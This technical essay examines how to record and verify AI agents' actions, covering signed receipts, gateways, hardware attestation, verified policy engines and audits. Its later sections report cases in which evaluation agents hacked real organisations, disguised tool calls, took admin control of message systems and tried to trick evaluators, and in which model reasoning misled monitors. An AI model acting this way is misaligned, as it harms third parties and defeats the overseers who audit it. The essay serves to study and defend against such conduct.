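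Figuera measured a prototype on a laptop. A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds. Maria's check took about 0.28 milliseconds, so she could verify 100,000 receipts in roughly half a minute. The test used a simulated log in the same program, so these times do not include sending the receipt over a network. Figuera suggests that services avoid a delay by answering the agent first and publishing in the background. However, a service that crashes after answering but before publishing could leave a payment without a receipt.

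### What Sello cannot show

Sello records only actions that involve a participating service. An empty log may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it worked only with local files and non-participating services. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, solely to get a web address it could cite. The owner would have received a Sello receipt only if that site participated. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote. A later section discusses what incentives services might have to adopt it.

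The search also covers only tokens Maria knows about. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file. Under Sello, a receipt for that deletion would carry the hash of the found token, so a search for the agent's own token would miss it. If the found token did not contain an owner's key, the service would have no key to encrypt a receipt with.

A service can sign a false receipt, and might do so if it colludes with the operator. Figuera's answer is to use receipts from several services. A real purchase may produce receipts from a shop, a bank and a delivery company, so inventing one would require false receipts from all three. This makes fraud harder but doesn't rule it out, and many actions involve only one service.

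The log can also withhold entries. If twenty receipts match Maria's search and the log returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, Maria could download the whole log and search it herself, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. The prototype implements none of them. Rekor, the existing public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by token without extra software.

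Figuera sketches a way to detect missing receipts. Selected services would publish a regular signal during a session, whether or not the agent had called them, so a missing signal would be suspicious. But an operator who controls the network could block those signals too, and this part of the design has not been built either.

### Receipts that check the model's answer

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses receipts for a different purpose, to detect when a model gives its user false information. The harness runs each tool, records hashes of the input and output, extracts facts such as the number of results or the names of senders, and signs the receipt. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier but not the signing key.

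The model must then label each claim in its answer by source. The categories, which Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, include direct tool output, inference, outside testimony and absence. Software compares the labelled claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails from the plumber but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. It also flags claims that cite nonexistent receipts.

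Basu tested the system, called NabaOS, on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, including 1,200 that contained a planted error. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. The best other method in the test detected 68% of the errors.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
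| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The six kinds of error were equally common, so the average of these rates should match the overall figure, but it is 87%. Basu also describes the detection of invented tool calls as deterministic but does not explain why the system missed almost 6% of them. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones. A model that deliberately mislabels inferences as tool output could also avoid part of the check.

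These receipts would not help Maria in a dispute with the bank. Basu signs them with an authentication code, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a receipt could also have forged it. Basu says the code protects the count of results, but it covers neither the count nor the extracted facts. The model cannot edit stored receipts, so this gap matters little against it, but someone with access to the storage could change those fields unnoticed.

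### Three actions and their traces

Suppose the invoice agent pays the thief through the payment tool, deletes a folder of old invoices from the laptop, and runs a script that secretly uploads Maria's login keys. The table shows what each design would record if it worked as intended.

| Design | Payment through the bank | Deletion of local files | Hidden script |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | Whatever the agent reports | Whatever the agent reports | At most the command, if the agent reports it |
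| Harness receipts (Gupta, Basu) | The call, with hashes of its arguments and result | One tool call or command | One command |
| Gateway (Sharif) | The approval and the payment | Nothing, unless file tools run behind the gateway | Nothing, unless commands run behind it |
| Sello | A receipt signed by the bank | Nothing | Nothing, unless the receiving site takes part |
| System calls (AgentSpy) | A connection to the bank | The program used and the paths deleted | The key file opened and the host contacted |

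Only the bank can confirm that the transfer happened, and it has no information about Maria's files. The operating system's record is the most informative about the deletion and the script, but Maria could have edited it before showing it to anyone else. A gateway that kept a copy of the arguments could identify the payee, which the system calls don't include.

The hidden script might also send a payment order straight to the bank, like the home-made payment tool described earlier. Neither the harness's log nor the gateway's would show the payment, but the bank would still issue a receipt if the script presented Maria's token. The strongest argument for having services sign receipts is that the record exists whichever route the agent took.

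### What a mismatch proves

To compare such records, an investigator must work out which entries belong together, even though other programs on the laptop make system calls at the same time as the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to capture both the agent's exchanges with its model and the system calls that follow. The investigator can then connect a file access to the message that led to it.

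If two records disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement does not reveal which. Figuera argues that when an agent's log contains a call that no receipt confirms, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. But the cause may be a more innocent gap in Sello itself, such as the service crashing before it published the receipt or the log failing to return it.

The opposite mismatch is easier to interpret. Suppose the bank has an order for 180 euros signed with the agent's key, but the harness's log shows no payment. The bank could not have produced that signature, so someone with access to the key sent the order and the log is incomplete. A crash, a bug or a deliberate omission could explain the gap. A crash is a less convincing explanation if the harness is designed to log each payment before sending it.

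Totals can reveal omissions that nobody thought to look for. If Maria's account held 1,000 euros in the morning and 820 in the evening, the payments and deposits in a complete log must add up to a net loss of 180 euros. Comparing lists of her files from before and after the session provides a similar check on deletions. Neither check would reveal the theft of the login keys, because reading a file doesn't change the balance or the list of files.

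Agreement between records is stronger evidence when the records are more independent. If a harness and a gateway both copy the agent's report, they also copy any mistakes in it. The bank's receipt and the laptop's log of system calls come from different parties, so anyone trying to falsify the account of the payment would have to deceive or corrupt both.

In the original theft, though, the agent's log, the gateway's entries and the bank's receipt may all match, because each could correctly record the same payment of 180 euros to the thief's account number.

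## Proving which software enforced the rules and kept the log

Suppose Maria's agent runs on a hosting company's server. The company tells her and the bank that its gateway refuses any payment above 200 euros and logs every decision. It publishes the gateway's source code and signs the log, but it could still be running an altered copy that skips the check for some customers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry can show which key signed it but not which software produced it. So far, Maria and the bank have to take the company's word for which software is running.

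### How attestation works

Attestation replaces that assurance with a statement signed by hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even an administrator with root access, whom PunkGo cannot defend against, should be unable to read or change what runs inside.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describe nearly the same procedure. For Maria's gateway, it would have six steps:

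1. The company publishes the gateway's source code, its policy and instructions for building the program.
2. Anyone who wants to check the company's claim builds the program and computes its hash.
3. When the server loads the gateway into the enclave, the hardware hashes what it loads. The result is the measurement.
4. The bank sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of data from the gateway, such as the payment order and the decision on it.
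6. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the hash from step 2.

The bank checks the signature by following a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer or, for some enclaves, the cloud provider. The nonce prevents the company from reusing an old report from when it ran the right software. The hash of the order and decision ties the report to one payment.

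Step 2 requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they insert dates or folder names into the program, and one different byte changes the measurement. Without a reproducible build, the bank can confirm that the server loaded a particular program, but not that the program came from the published source.

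The measurement also has to cover settings that affect enforcement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) presents a relay between agents and model providers that runs in an enclave on Amazon's servers. For some speed tests, its developers built a version whose destination policy pointed to a local server. That version had a different measurement, so a client that accepts only the original measurement would reject it. If a gateway loads its policy after launch, the bank needs separate evidence of which policy was loaded.

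Jin and colleagues generate a new report for each answer, which takes about 100 milliseconds. A busy gateway can instead put the hash of a signing key's certificate in one report and sign its log entries with that key. Airlock does this and also includes an identifier for the machine's current boot. If someone copied the report to the top of a forged log, the key or the identifier would not match.

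### After the program has started

A measurement describes the software at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug in the gateway an hour later. Keeping the gateway small enough to examine, as Anderson's panel required, therefore still matters.

The provider can also change the software after a client has checked it. In an example from *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an agent has permission to update a support ticket through a remote tool server. Before the call arrives, the provider switches the server back to an older, vulnerable version. The agent's login and any attestation the agent checked when it connected remain valid.

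Ding and colleagues propose giving each risky tool call a short-lived permission tied to recent evidence about the software that will carry it out. A gate on the provider's side checks this permission immediately before the tool runs. In their tests, attestation only at connection failed to stop some attacks, while the full design blocked every type of attack they tried and allowed all the legitimate tasks. The guarantee does not cover calls that can reach the tool without passing through the gate.

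### Policy engines and logs in secure hardware

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an enclave together with a published safety filter, so that a developer could prove the filter had run while keeping the agent's instructions private. When they altered the filter's code, the report or the answer, verification failed every time.

The hardware takes its measurement before the private part of the agent enters the enclave, so the measurement does not cover that part. If the private part can run commands in the enclave, it might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting it to prompts, with no executable code. This would protect the filter but rule out agents whose private parts include programs.

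*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. Omega's policy engine and logging are meant to run at a higher privilege level than the agents. The log links each action to the agent, its input and the policy in force, and users receive the relevant entries with the result.

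Attesting everything from scratch takes 8.3 seconds for Omega's platform and 15.6 seconds for the language model. Omega therefore reuses these measurements and adds only what is new, which takes about 200 milliseconds for a request and its answer. Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to show that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system computed the result. However, their prototype lacks the hardware separation between privilege levels that would stop a hijacked agent from altering the policy engine. They estimate that adding it would slow agents by at most 0.03%.

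Airlock separates the agent from its supervisor more strictly by running each in its own confidential virtual machine. Firmware allows the agent's machine to share memory only with the supervisor's machine, which checks every file and network request. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and gives the agent fake ones. An agent that took over its whole operating system would still have to send its requests through these checks.

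The supervisor sends its log to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and it opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has confirmed the entry. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, the earlier entries survive, except perhaps the last few seconds of file accesses and unencrypted requests. The log records the destinations of network traffic but not its contents, so it would not show whom Maria's agent had paid.

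The table compares the cost of these designs.

| System | What runs in secure hardware | Slowdown | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The agent and a safety filter | 25% to 38% | Amazon enclave, with the model outside it |
| Omega | Agents, model, policy engine and log | 7% compared with ordinary virtual machines, 36% compared with containers | AMD and Nvidia hardware, without the separation of privilege levels |
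| Airlock | The agent in one virtual machine, policy checks and log in another | 7%, plus a further 4% for the outside ledger | A development board that imitates Arm's secure hardware |
| ACLE-MCP | The remote tool's software, if the provider has suitable hardware | 25.7% at the 95th percentile of response times | Local simulation with simulated attestation |

The Airlock figures are the most uncertain, because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. Network-heavy work slowed the most, but users would notice little of the slowdown because model calls took over 70% of the time. Cost can be a bigger obstacle than delay. Jin and colleagues paid 19.2 cents an hour for a server large enough to hold the enclave, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

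These systems also differ in how much software a verifier has to trust. Airlock's supervisor includes a complete Linux kernel, so its code is far too large to check line by line. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, reports that protecting one component does not protect the storage, tools and other agents it works with. The survey found no established framework that combines the available parts into a complete system.

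Verifying which model chose an action is harder still. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that Google offered confidential virtual machines but did not document their use in the service that answers users' Gemini requests. Anthropic's signatures let its own service recognise reasoning that Claude produced earlier, but they do not publicly prove how a model ran. Maria can manage without such a proof if the gateway treats every request as potentially hostile, whichever model it comes from.

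### Apple's public log of software versions

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a large working example of attestation for ordinary users. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process itself. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production version and list each release in an append-only log.

A user's device encrypts the key to its request so that only servers whose attested measurement appears in that log can decrypt it. Apple could still write a version of the server software that copies users' data, but devices would not send it anything unless Apple listed it publicly, where researchers could find it. *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for Apple staff, even during a serious outage, and aims to prevent attackers from singling out particular users.

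Software changes often, and few banks or phone owners will rebuild every release to make the comparison in step 6. With a public log, a device can accept any listed version while specialists inspect the releases. A harmful release could still run until somebody noticed it, so the log deters and exposes misconduct more than it prevents it. Inspection is also harder because researchers receive compiled images rather than source code.

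A hosting company could log its gateway versions the same way. Maria's agent would then send payment orders only to gateways running a listed version. But Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect the privacy of requests, not to show an outsider what an agent did.

The system now involves more companies. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that the new Siri uses a custom Gemini model and Nvidia processors. A month later, Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud*, reported that some features use Google's servers. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple says outside researchers can still check the design. Each additional hardware supplier generally gives a verifier another set of keys and measurements to trust.

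### Physical access to the machine

In 2025, researchers demonstrated several attacks on widely used secure server hardware from Intel and AMD. The attacks required physical access to the machine, and some exposed keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid report for software that never ran. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after learning of the leak.

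Attestation therefore requires trust in whoever physically controls the machine as well as in its manufacturer. Omega and Airlock both exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. If the gateway runs on a computer in Maria's home, its report is weak evidence for a bank that suspects Maria, because she could tamper with the hardware. A hosting company that owns its servers could do the same. If the company rents servers from a large cloud provider, it would probably need help from the provider's staff, which makes fraud harder.

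These attacks weaken the protection against the agent much less, because an instruction injected into an invoice can make the agent send malicious requests but does not give the thief physical access to the server.

### Proofs that do not depend on secure hardware

A formally verified policy engine comes with a mathematical proof that it interprets rules correctly. Amazon's open-source policy language, Cedar, has such an engine. Its developers modeled the engine in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides rules permitting it. They also test the production code against the model on many random inputs. The proofs cover only the model, but the tests are strong evidence that the production code matches it.

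*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) uses Cedar to decide whether an agent may release new software. The agent must collect signed statements from three separate systems, covering automated tests, code review and a security scan. Each statement must be recent and name this particular release request. Cedar then applies the policy to the facts in the statements. A verified engine prevents mistakes in that last step, but it cannot correct a false test result, and the proof that the engine is correct does not show that the operator ran it.

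Policy checks can be fast. *NOMOS* compiles a written policy into rules once, and each later decision takes about 3 microseconds. An alternative checker that uses a language model made 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations.

Another approach is deterministic replay, in which an auditor runs the published program on the recorded inputs and checks that it reaches the recorded decisions. The program must always return the same output for the same input. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a policy checker of this kind on 2,975 tool calls and got identical decisions whether it simulated checking before each call or checked the finished record. The auditor needs everything the checker used, including the state of any data it looked up, which could expose much of Maria's mail and finances. Replay also doesn't detect false inputs. If the operator recorded 180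 euros for a payment of 1,800, the program would correctly approve the recorded amount.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or trusting the operator's hardware. Producing such a proof for a language model still requires a great deal of computation. Basu cites one system, zkAgent, that needs minutes per query and another, zkLLM, that is thousands of times slower than running the model. A proof for the policy check alone should require far less, because comparing an amount with a limit is a tiny computation.

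| Method | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software the hardware loaded | Special hardware and usually some delay | Later compromise, physical attacks and bugs |
| Verified policy engine | That the engine interprets policies correctly | Expert work before release | Whether the engine ran, and on what facts |
| Deterministic replay | That recorded inputs lead to recorded decisions | Storing and disclosing the inputs | Whether the inputs are true and complete |
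| Zero-knowledge proof | That a computation gave a stated result | Very slow for large models | Whether the inputs are true and the action was harmless |

Running a verified engine inside an enclave would be sensible for Maria's gateway. Attestation would show that the engine was loaded, and the proof would make mistakes in its decisions less likely. Replay could also help an auditor with permission to see the inputs.

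### From verified execution to verified safety

It is tempting to infer from all this that a verified agent is safe. The inference runs as follows:

1. Every action passes the check.
2. The check applies the published policy.
3. The policy forbids every harmful action.
4. Therefore, no harmful action occurs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and there are good ways to support the claim that every action passes the check. Airlock leaves the agent's machine no connection to the outside except through the check. *Proof of Execution* (2026) gives credentials only to the component that carries out actions, so the agent cannot act without that component. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the check must receive an accurate description of each event. If a harness reports 180 euros to the checker but sends 1,800, even a perfect policy would fail to stop the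 transfer.

Attestation and verified engines provide evidence that the check applies the published policy. This evidence has limits, especially if someone can attack the hardware, but better engineering can strengthen it.

The claim that the policy forbids every harmful action is different, because somebody has to define harm using only the information that the check receives. As with CaMeL's labels, that information can be identical for an honest change of banks and a thief's account number. Any policy must then make the same decision in both cases, so it will either allow the theft or refuse the honest payment.

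The policy could require a signed statement from the receiving bank that the account belongs to the plumber's firm, much like the signed test results required before a software release. The check would then receive different inputs in the two situations. However, the bank's statement would have to be true, and the policy's author would have to think to require it.

Tests of attested systems also show that protection depends on the policy. Omega's designers tested five kinds of attack, which succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without a policy and in none with one. But they wrote a policy for each attack scenario already knowing the attacker's goal. In one scenario, injected text told the agent to add 1,000 to every transfer. The policy only asked the user to approve the transfer, so the 0% result depends on the user refusing. In Jin and colleagues' tests, attestation proved that the content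 filter had run on all the unsafe material, but the filter caught only 54% of it.

Translating a written policy into rules leaves room for choice. *NOMOS* had two language models compile the same airline policy. One produced 10 rules and the other 14, with no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed. A verified engine would enforce either set faithfully. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses fixed rules, warns that enforcing rules deterministically does not make them correct. It recommends having independent authors write tests, and deliberately changing the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes. Such tests can find omissions but cannot show that none remain.

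A general assistant's policy also has to change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project and then to summarise the issue. The agent needs permission to write one comment for the first task, but only permission to read for the second. By the second task, the agent has read text from outsiders, so a policy drafted by a model carries the same risk as in Progent.

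*Kairos* (2026) guarantees that the agent stays confined, whatever model runs it, but treats the correctness of authorisation decisions as something researchers can only measure.

### Why narrow guarantees are still worth having

A defender of verification can reply that nobody needs to define all harm at once. For example, the guarantee "no payment above 200 euros" forbids only payments above that amount, which a policy can express exactly. The difficult premise is then true by definition, and the argument fully supports its narrower conclusion, provided that every payment goes through the check, the hardware and code are sound, and the reported amounts are accurate.

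This reply seems right. A limit of this kind holds however clever or deceptive the model is, and it still holds when the developer replaces the model. Similar guarantees could keep the agent from writing outside one folder or connecting to an unlisted website.

Some limits don't require attestation. The bank can enforce Maria's 200-euro limit itself because it processes the payment. Attestation is more useful when the party relying on a limit cannot enforce it, such as when Maria wants to cap spending across several banks or keep her files from leaving the hosting company's server. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could also use attestation to confirm that a request came from an agent confined by a known policy.

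People may mistake a narrow guarantee for a broad one. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent whose developer deliberately gets misleading advice past an attested filter, then shows users a valid proof that the filter ran. They therefore warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. Maria's gateway could accurately be labeled "refuses every payment above 200 euros", but not "verified safe".

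## Reading the records: audit, detection and privacy

A gateway can refuse every payment above 200 euros and log all its decisions, but a 180-euro payment to a thief can still go unnoticed if nobody reads the log. Logging only produces the record. Live monitoring checks actions while the agent is working, early enough to stop it. An audit uses the record to determine whether the agent complied with a standard, such as the owner's instructions, a company's policy or a law.

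An audit usually comes too late to stop a payment, but an auditor can use information that emerged afterwards, including the plumber's complaint that no money arrived, and can ask the bank for its own records.

### What an auditor needs besides a list of actions

Suppose an auditor receives a true and complete list of the invoice agent's actions, including a transfer of 180 euros at 14:05. The list alone doesn't show whether the transfer broke a rule. That depends on the policy in force at 14:05, which may differ from today's if Maria has since lowered her limit. A well-designed log therefore stores a hash of the policy with each decision, and its operator saves the old versions of the policy.

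The auditor also needs the grant, to check that Maria signed it and had not revoked it. The auditor needs the approval too, including the text of the prompt she saw, because if the prompt showed only an amount, her click is weak evidence that she agreed to the payee.

The model's full input, including the invoice, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and anything kept in memory, is the hardest part to preserve. An agent may have paid the wrong account because it followed an injected instruction or because it copied a digit wrongly. The input helps to show which happened, and therefore whether to tighten the limits on payees or add a check on the number.

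### Reconstructing the intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to assemble such a record after the fact in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. The incident suggests how hard it can be to find out what agents did. It is poor evidence of what an agent on a user's computer would do, because OpenAI was running a laboratory test of how well models can attack software, with the usual safeguards off.

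Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its reconstruction of the attack. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. At one minute per group, a person would need more than 100 hours to review them all.

The record of the agents' actions came from logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the attack, matched the entries to commands, and compared them with logs from its own platform. The comparison mattered because the agents fully controlled the outside server and could have altered anything stored there.

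The reconstruction is incomplete because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the data the agents had encrypted. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the key, because the rest were in unreadable form.

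Investigators also had to determine whether the agents had copied data in bulk from an internal database they had read from. Network logs ruled this out, noze reports. Investigators can draw that kind of conclusion from a record of how much data left the system, but not from a partial list of commands.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to help reconstruct the timeline from the recovered events, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours when it would usually take days, but the disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis.

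Hugging Face first tried commercial hosted models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

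### Comparing it with OpenAI's records

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July, which fits Hugging Face's timeline. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July by comparing credentials. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server, which strengthened the match.

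OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were also leaving each other messages on an internal service, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led them to discover that agents had taken over that service. OpenAI shut it down and made repairs, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

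Similarly, according to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals, but the company did not rate them as serious enough or connect them while the attack was running. Both companies had records and alerts but were slower to judge what these meant.

OpenAI's transcripts also changed the account of how many agents were involved and what they were trying to do. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent trying to steal the solutions to its test. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 700 agents took part. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas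 OpenAI's report, like Hugging Face's, describes an attempt to steal solutions. Hugging Face could hardly have settled the question from its own logs, because the agents could have used the same commands for either purpose. The researchers had more direct evidence in the agents' stated reasons, though these can be misleading too.

Their evidence was incomplete as well. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' containers had restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

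In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised at least one tool call as something else. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no successful deletions, but could not rule them out because agents had administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. If the system had regularly sent a summary value to a witness outside the agents' reach, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had changed the earlier entries.

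### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

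The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three by the next day. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The review itself missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July scan relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and that the agents overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, which is to conduct an independent investigation. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January. A better judge of transcripts would not have caught it, because the judge never received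 those transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A broad scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is a strong result for a search of this size, but Claude could not have caught any incident the broad scan missed, because it never reviewed the other 98% of transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

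The standard also determines what a review can find. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such a scan could miss an agent deleting its owner's lecture notes, because that does not involve hacking a third party.

### Models as auditors

Some logs are too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in API credits. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and say the investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI.

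The agents made errors that a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often did not highlight the most important findings. The researchers spot-checked what they could but had to accept much of the analysis on trust.

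The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description. The first reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reading agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

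GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were partly using a model to audit its own conduct. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, but the company under investigation would then have to allow its records to be sent to a competitor's model or run that model itself.

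Some of these problems are easier to limit for a household or company log. An auditor can require the model to cite the number of every entry it relies on. Ordinary software can then confirm that each entry exists and add up the payments. The auditor can also insert known violations into a copy of the log and count how many the model misses, though these may be easier to find than real ones.

### Log entries that mislead the reader

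An auditor who reads an agent's reasoning may better understand a mistake, but may also be persuaded that there was none. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that conclusion in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual tool results from its run, without the preceding transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

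The same reasoning misled an automated monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, an internal research model eventually realised its target was real and wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged this run because of that admission and found nothing suspicious when it read only the actions. Anthropic also replayed the incidents through Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that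 run looked like an ordinary security exercise. A sensible auditor would therefore have a model read each transcript with and without the reasoning, and have a person check anything that either reading flags.

Outsiders can also put text in the log to mislead an auditor. The log of the plumber's task contains the text of the invoice, so the thief could add a line to the invoice saying that the firm's accountant has already verified the new account. A model that reads the log later might accept this as evidence. Agents sometimes try something similar. OpenAI reports that its models produced outputs meant to trick the software that evaluated them.

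The defences are the same as for any agent that reads untrusted text. They include labelling text that came from outsiders and withholding tools that can change anything. These defences protect the audit's integrity, but they don't reduce how much the auditor can read about Maria.

### A record of the owner's life

A log detailed enough to explain the agent's mistake may contain Maria's mail, bank balance and medical appointments. It also contains information about people who never chose to use the agent, such as the plumber. On a company laptop, it can show when an employee started work, which messages they opened and how many drafts they discarded. Logs may also contain passwords, which is one reason Hugging Face benefited from keeping its analysis in-house.

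Zhang argues for a complete record by extending a person's right of access to data about themselves so that it also covers actions software takes on their behalf. This supports letting Maria read her own log, but it does not give her bank or her employer the same right. Zhang also limits the principle to a person's own hardware, so it offers little to an employee whose employer owns the laptop and the log.

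Every additional reader adds another place the record can leak from. METR, which handles confidential transcripts from AI developers, reports that attackers probed its public systems in May 2026 and tried unsuccessfully to obtain internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake.

One solution is for the auditor to examine the records where they are kept. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published a report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information. Similarly, Maria could run an auditing model on her own computer and send the bank only the model's findings and the log entries that support them. The bank would then need evidence that she had run the agreed model on the whole log, which attestation could partly provide.

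### Hiding and deleting content

Several techniques let a log keeper protect content without giving up tamper evidence. The simplest is to put a hash of the content in the log and keep the content elsewhere. Since anyone can guess and hash a likely amount, the keeper first adds a salt, a long random number that stays secret:

h = H(salt ‖ content)

Maria can later prove what an entry contained by giving the auditor the content and the salt. Until then, the auditor can confirm that the entry exists but cannot search its content for problems. If Maria has lost the content, she cannot recover it from the hash.

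Redaction reveals part of an entry. If the keeper salts and hashes each field separately, a payment entry can have the hash

H(h_time ‖ h_tool ‖ h_payee ‖ h_amount ‖ h_message).

Maria can then disclose the payee and amount with their salts, and supply only the hashes of the other three fields. The auditor can verify that the disclosed fields are genuine and that Maria has not changed the hidden ones. But she chooses what to hide, and the message might be the only evidence that the agent followed an injected instruction.

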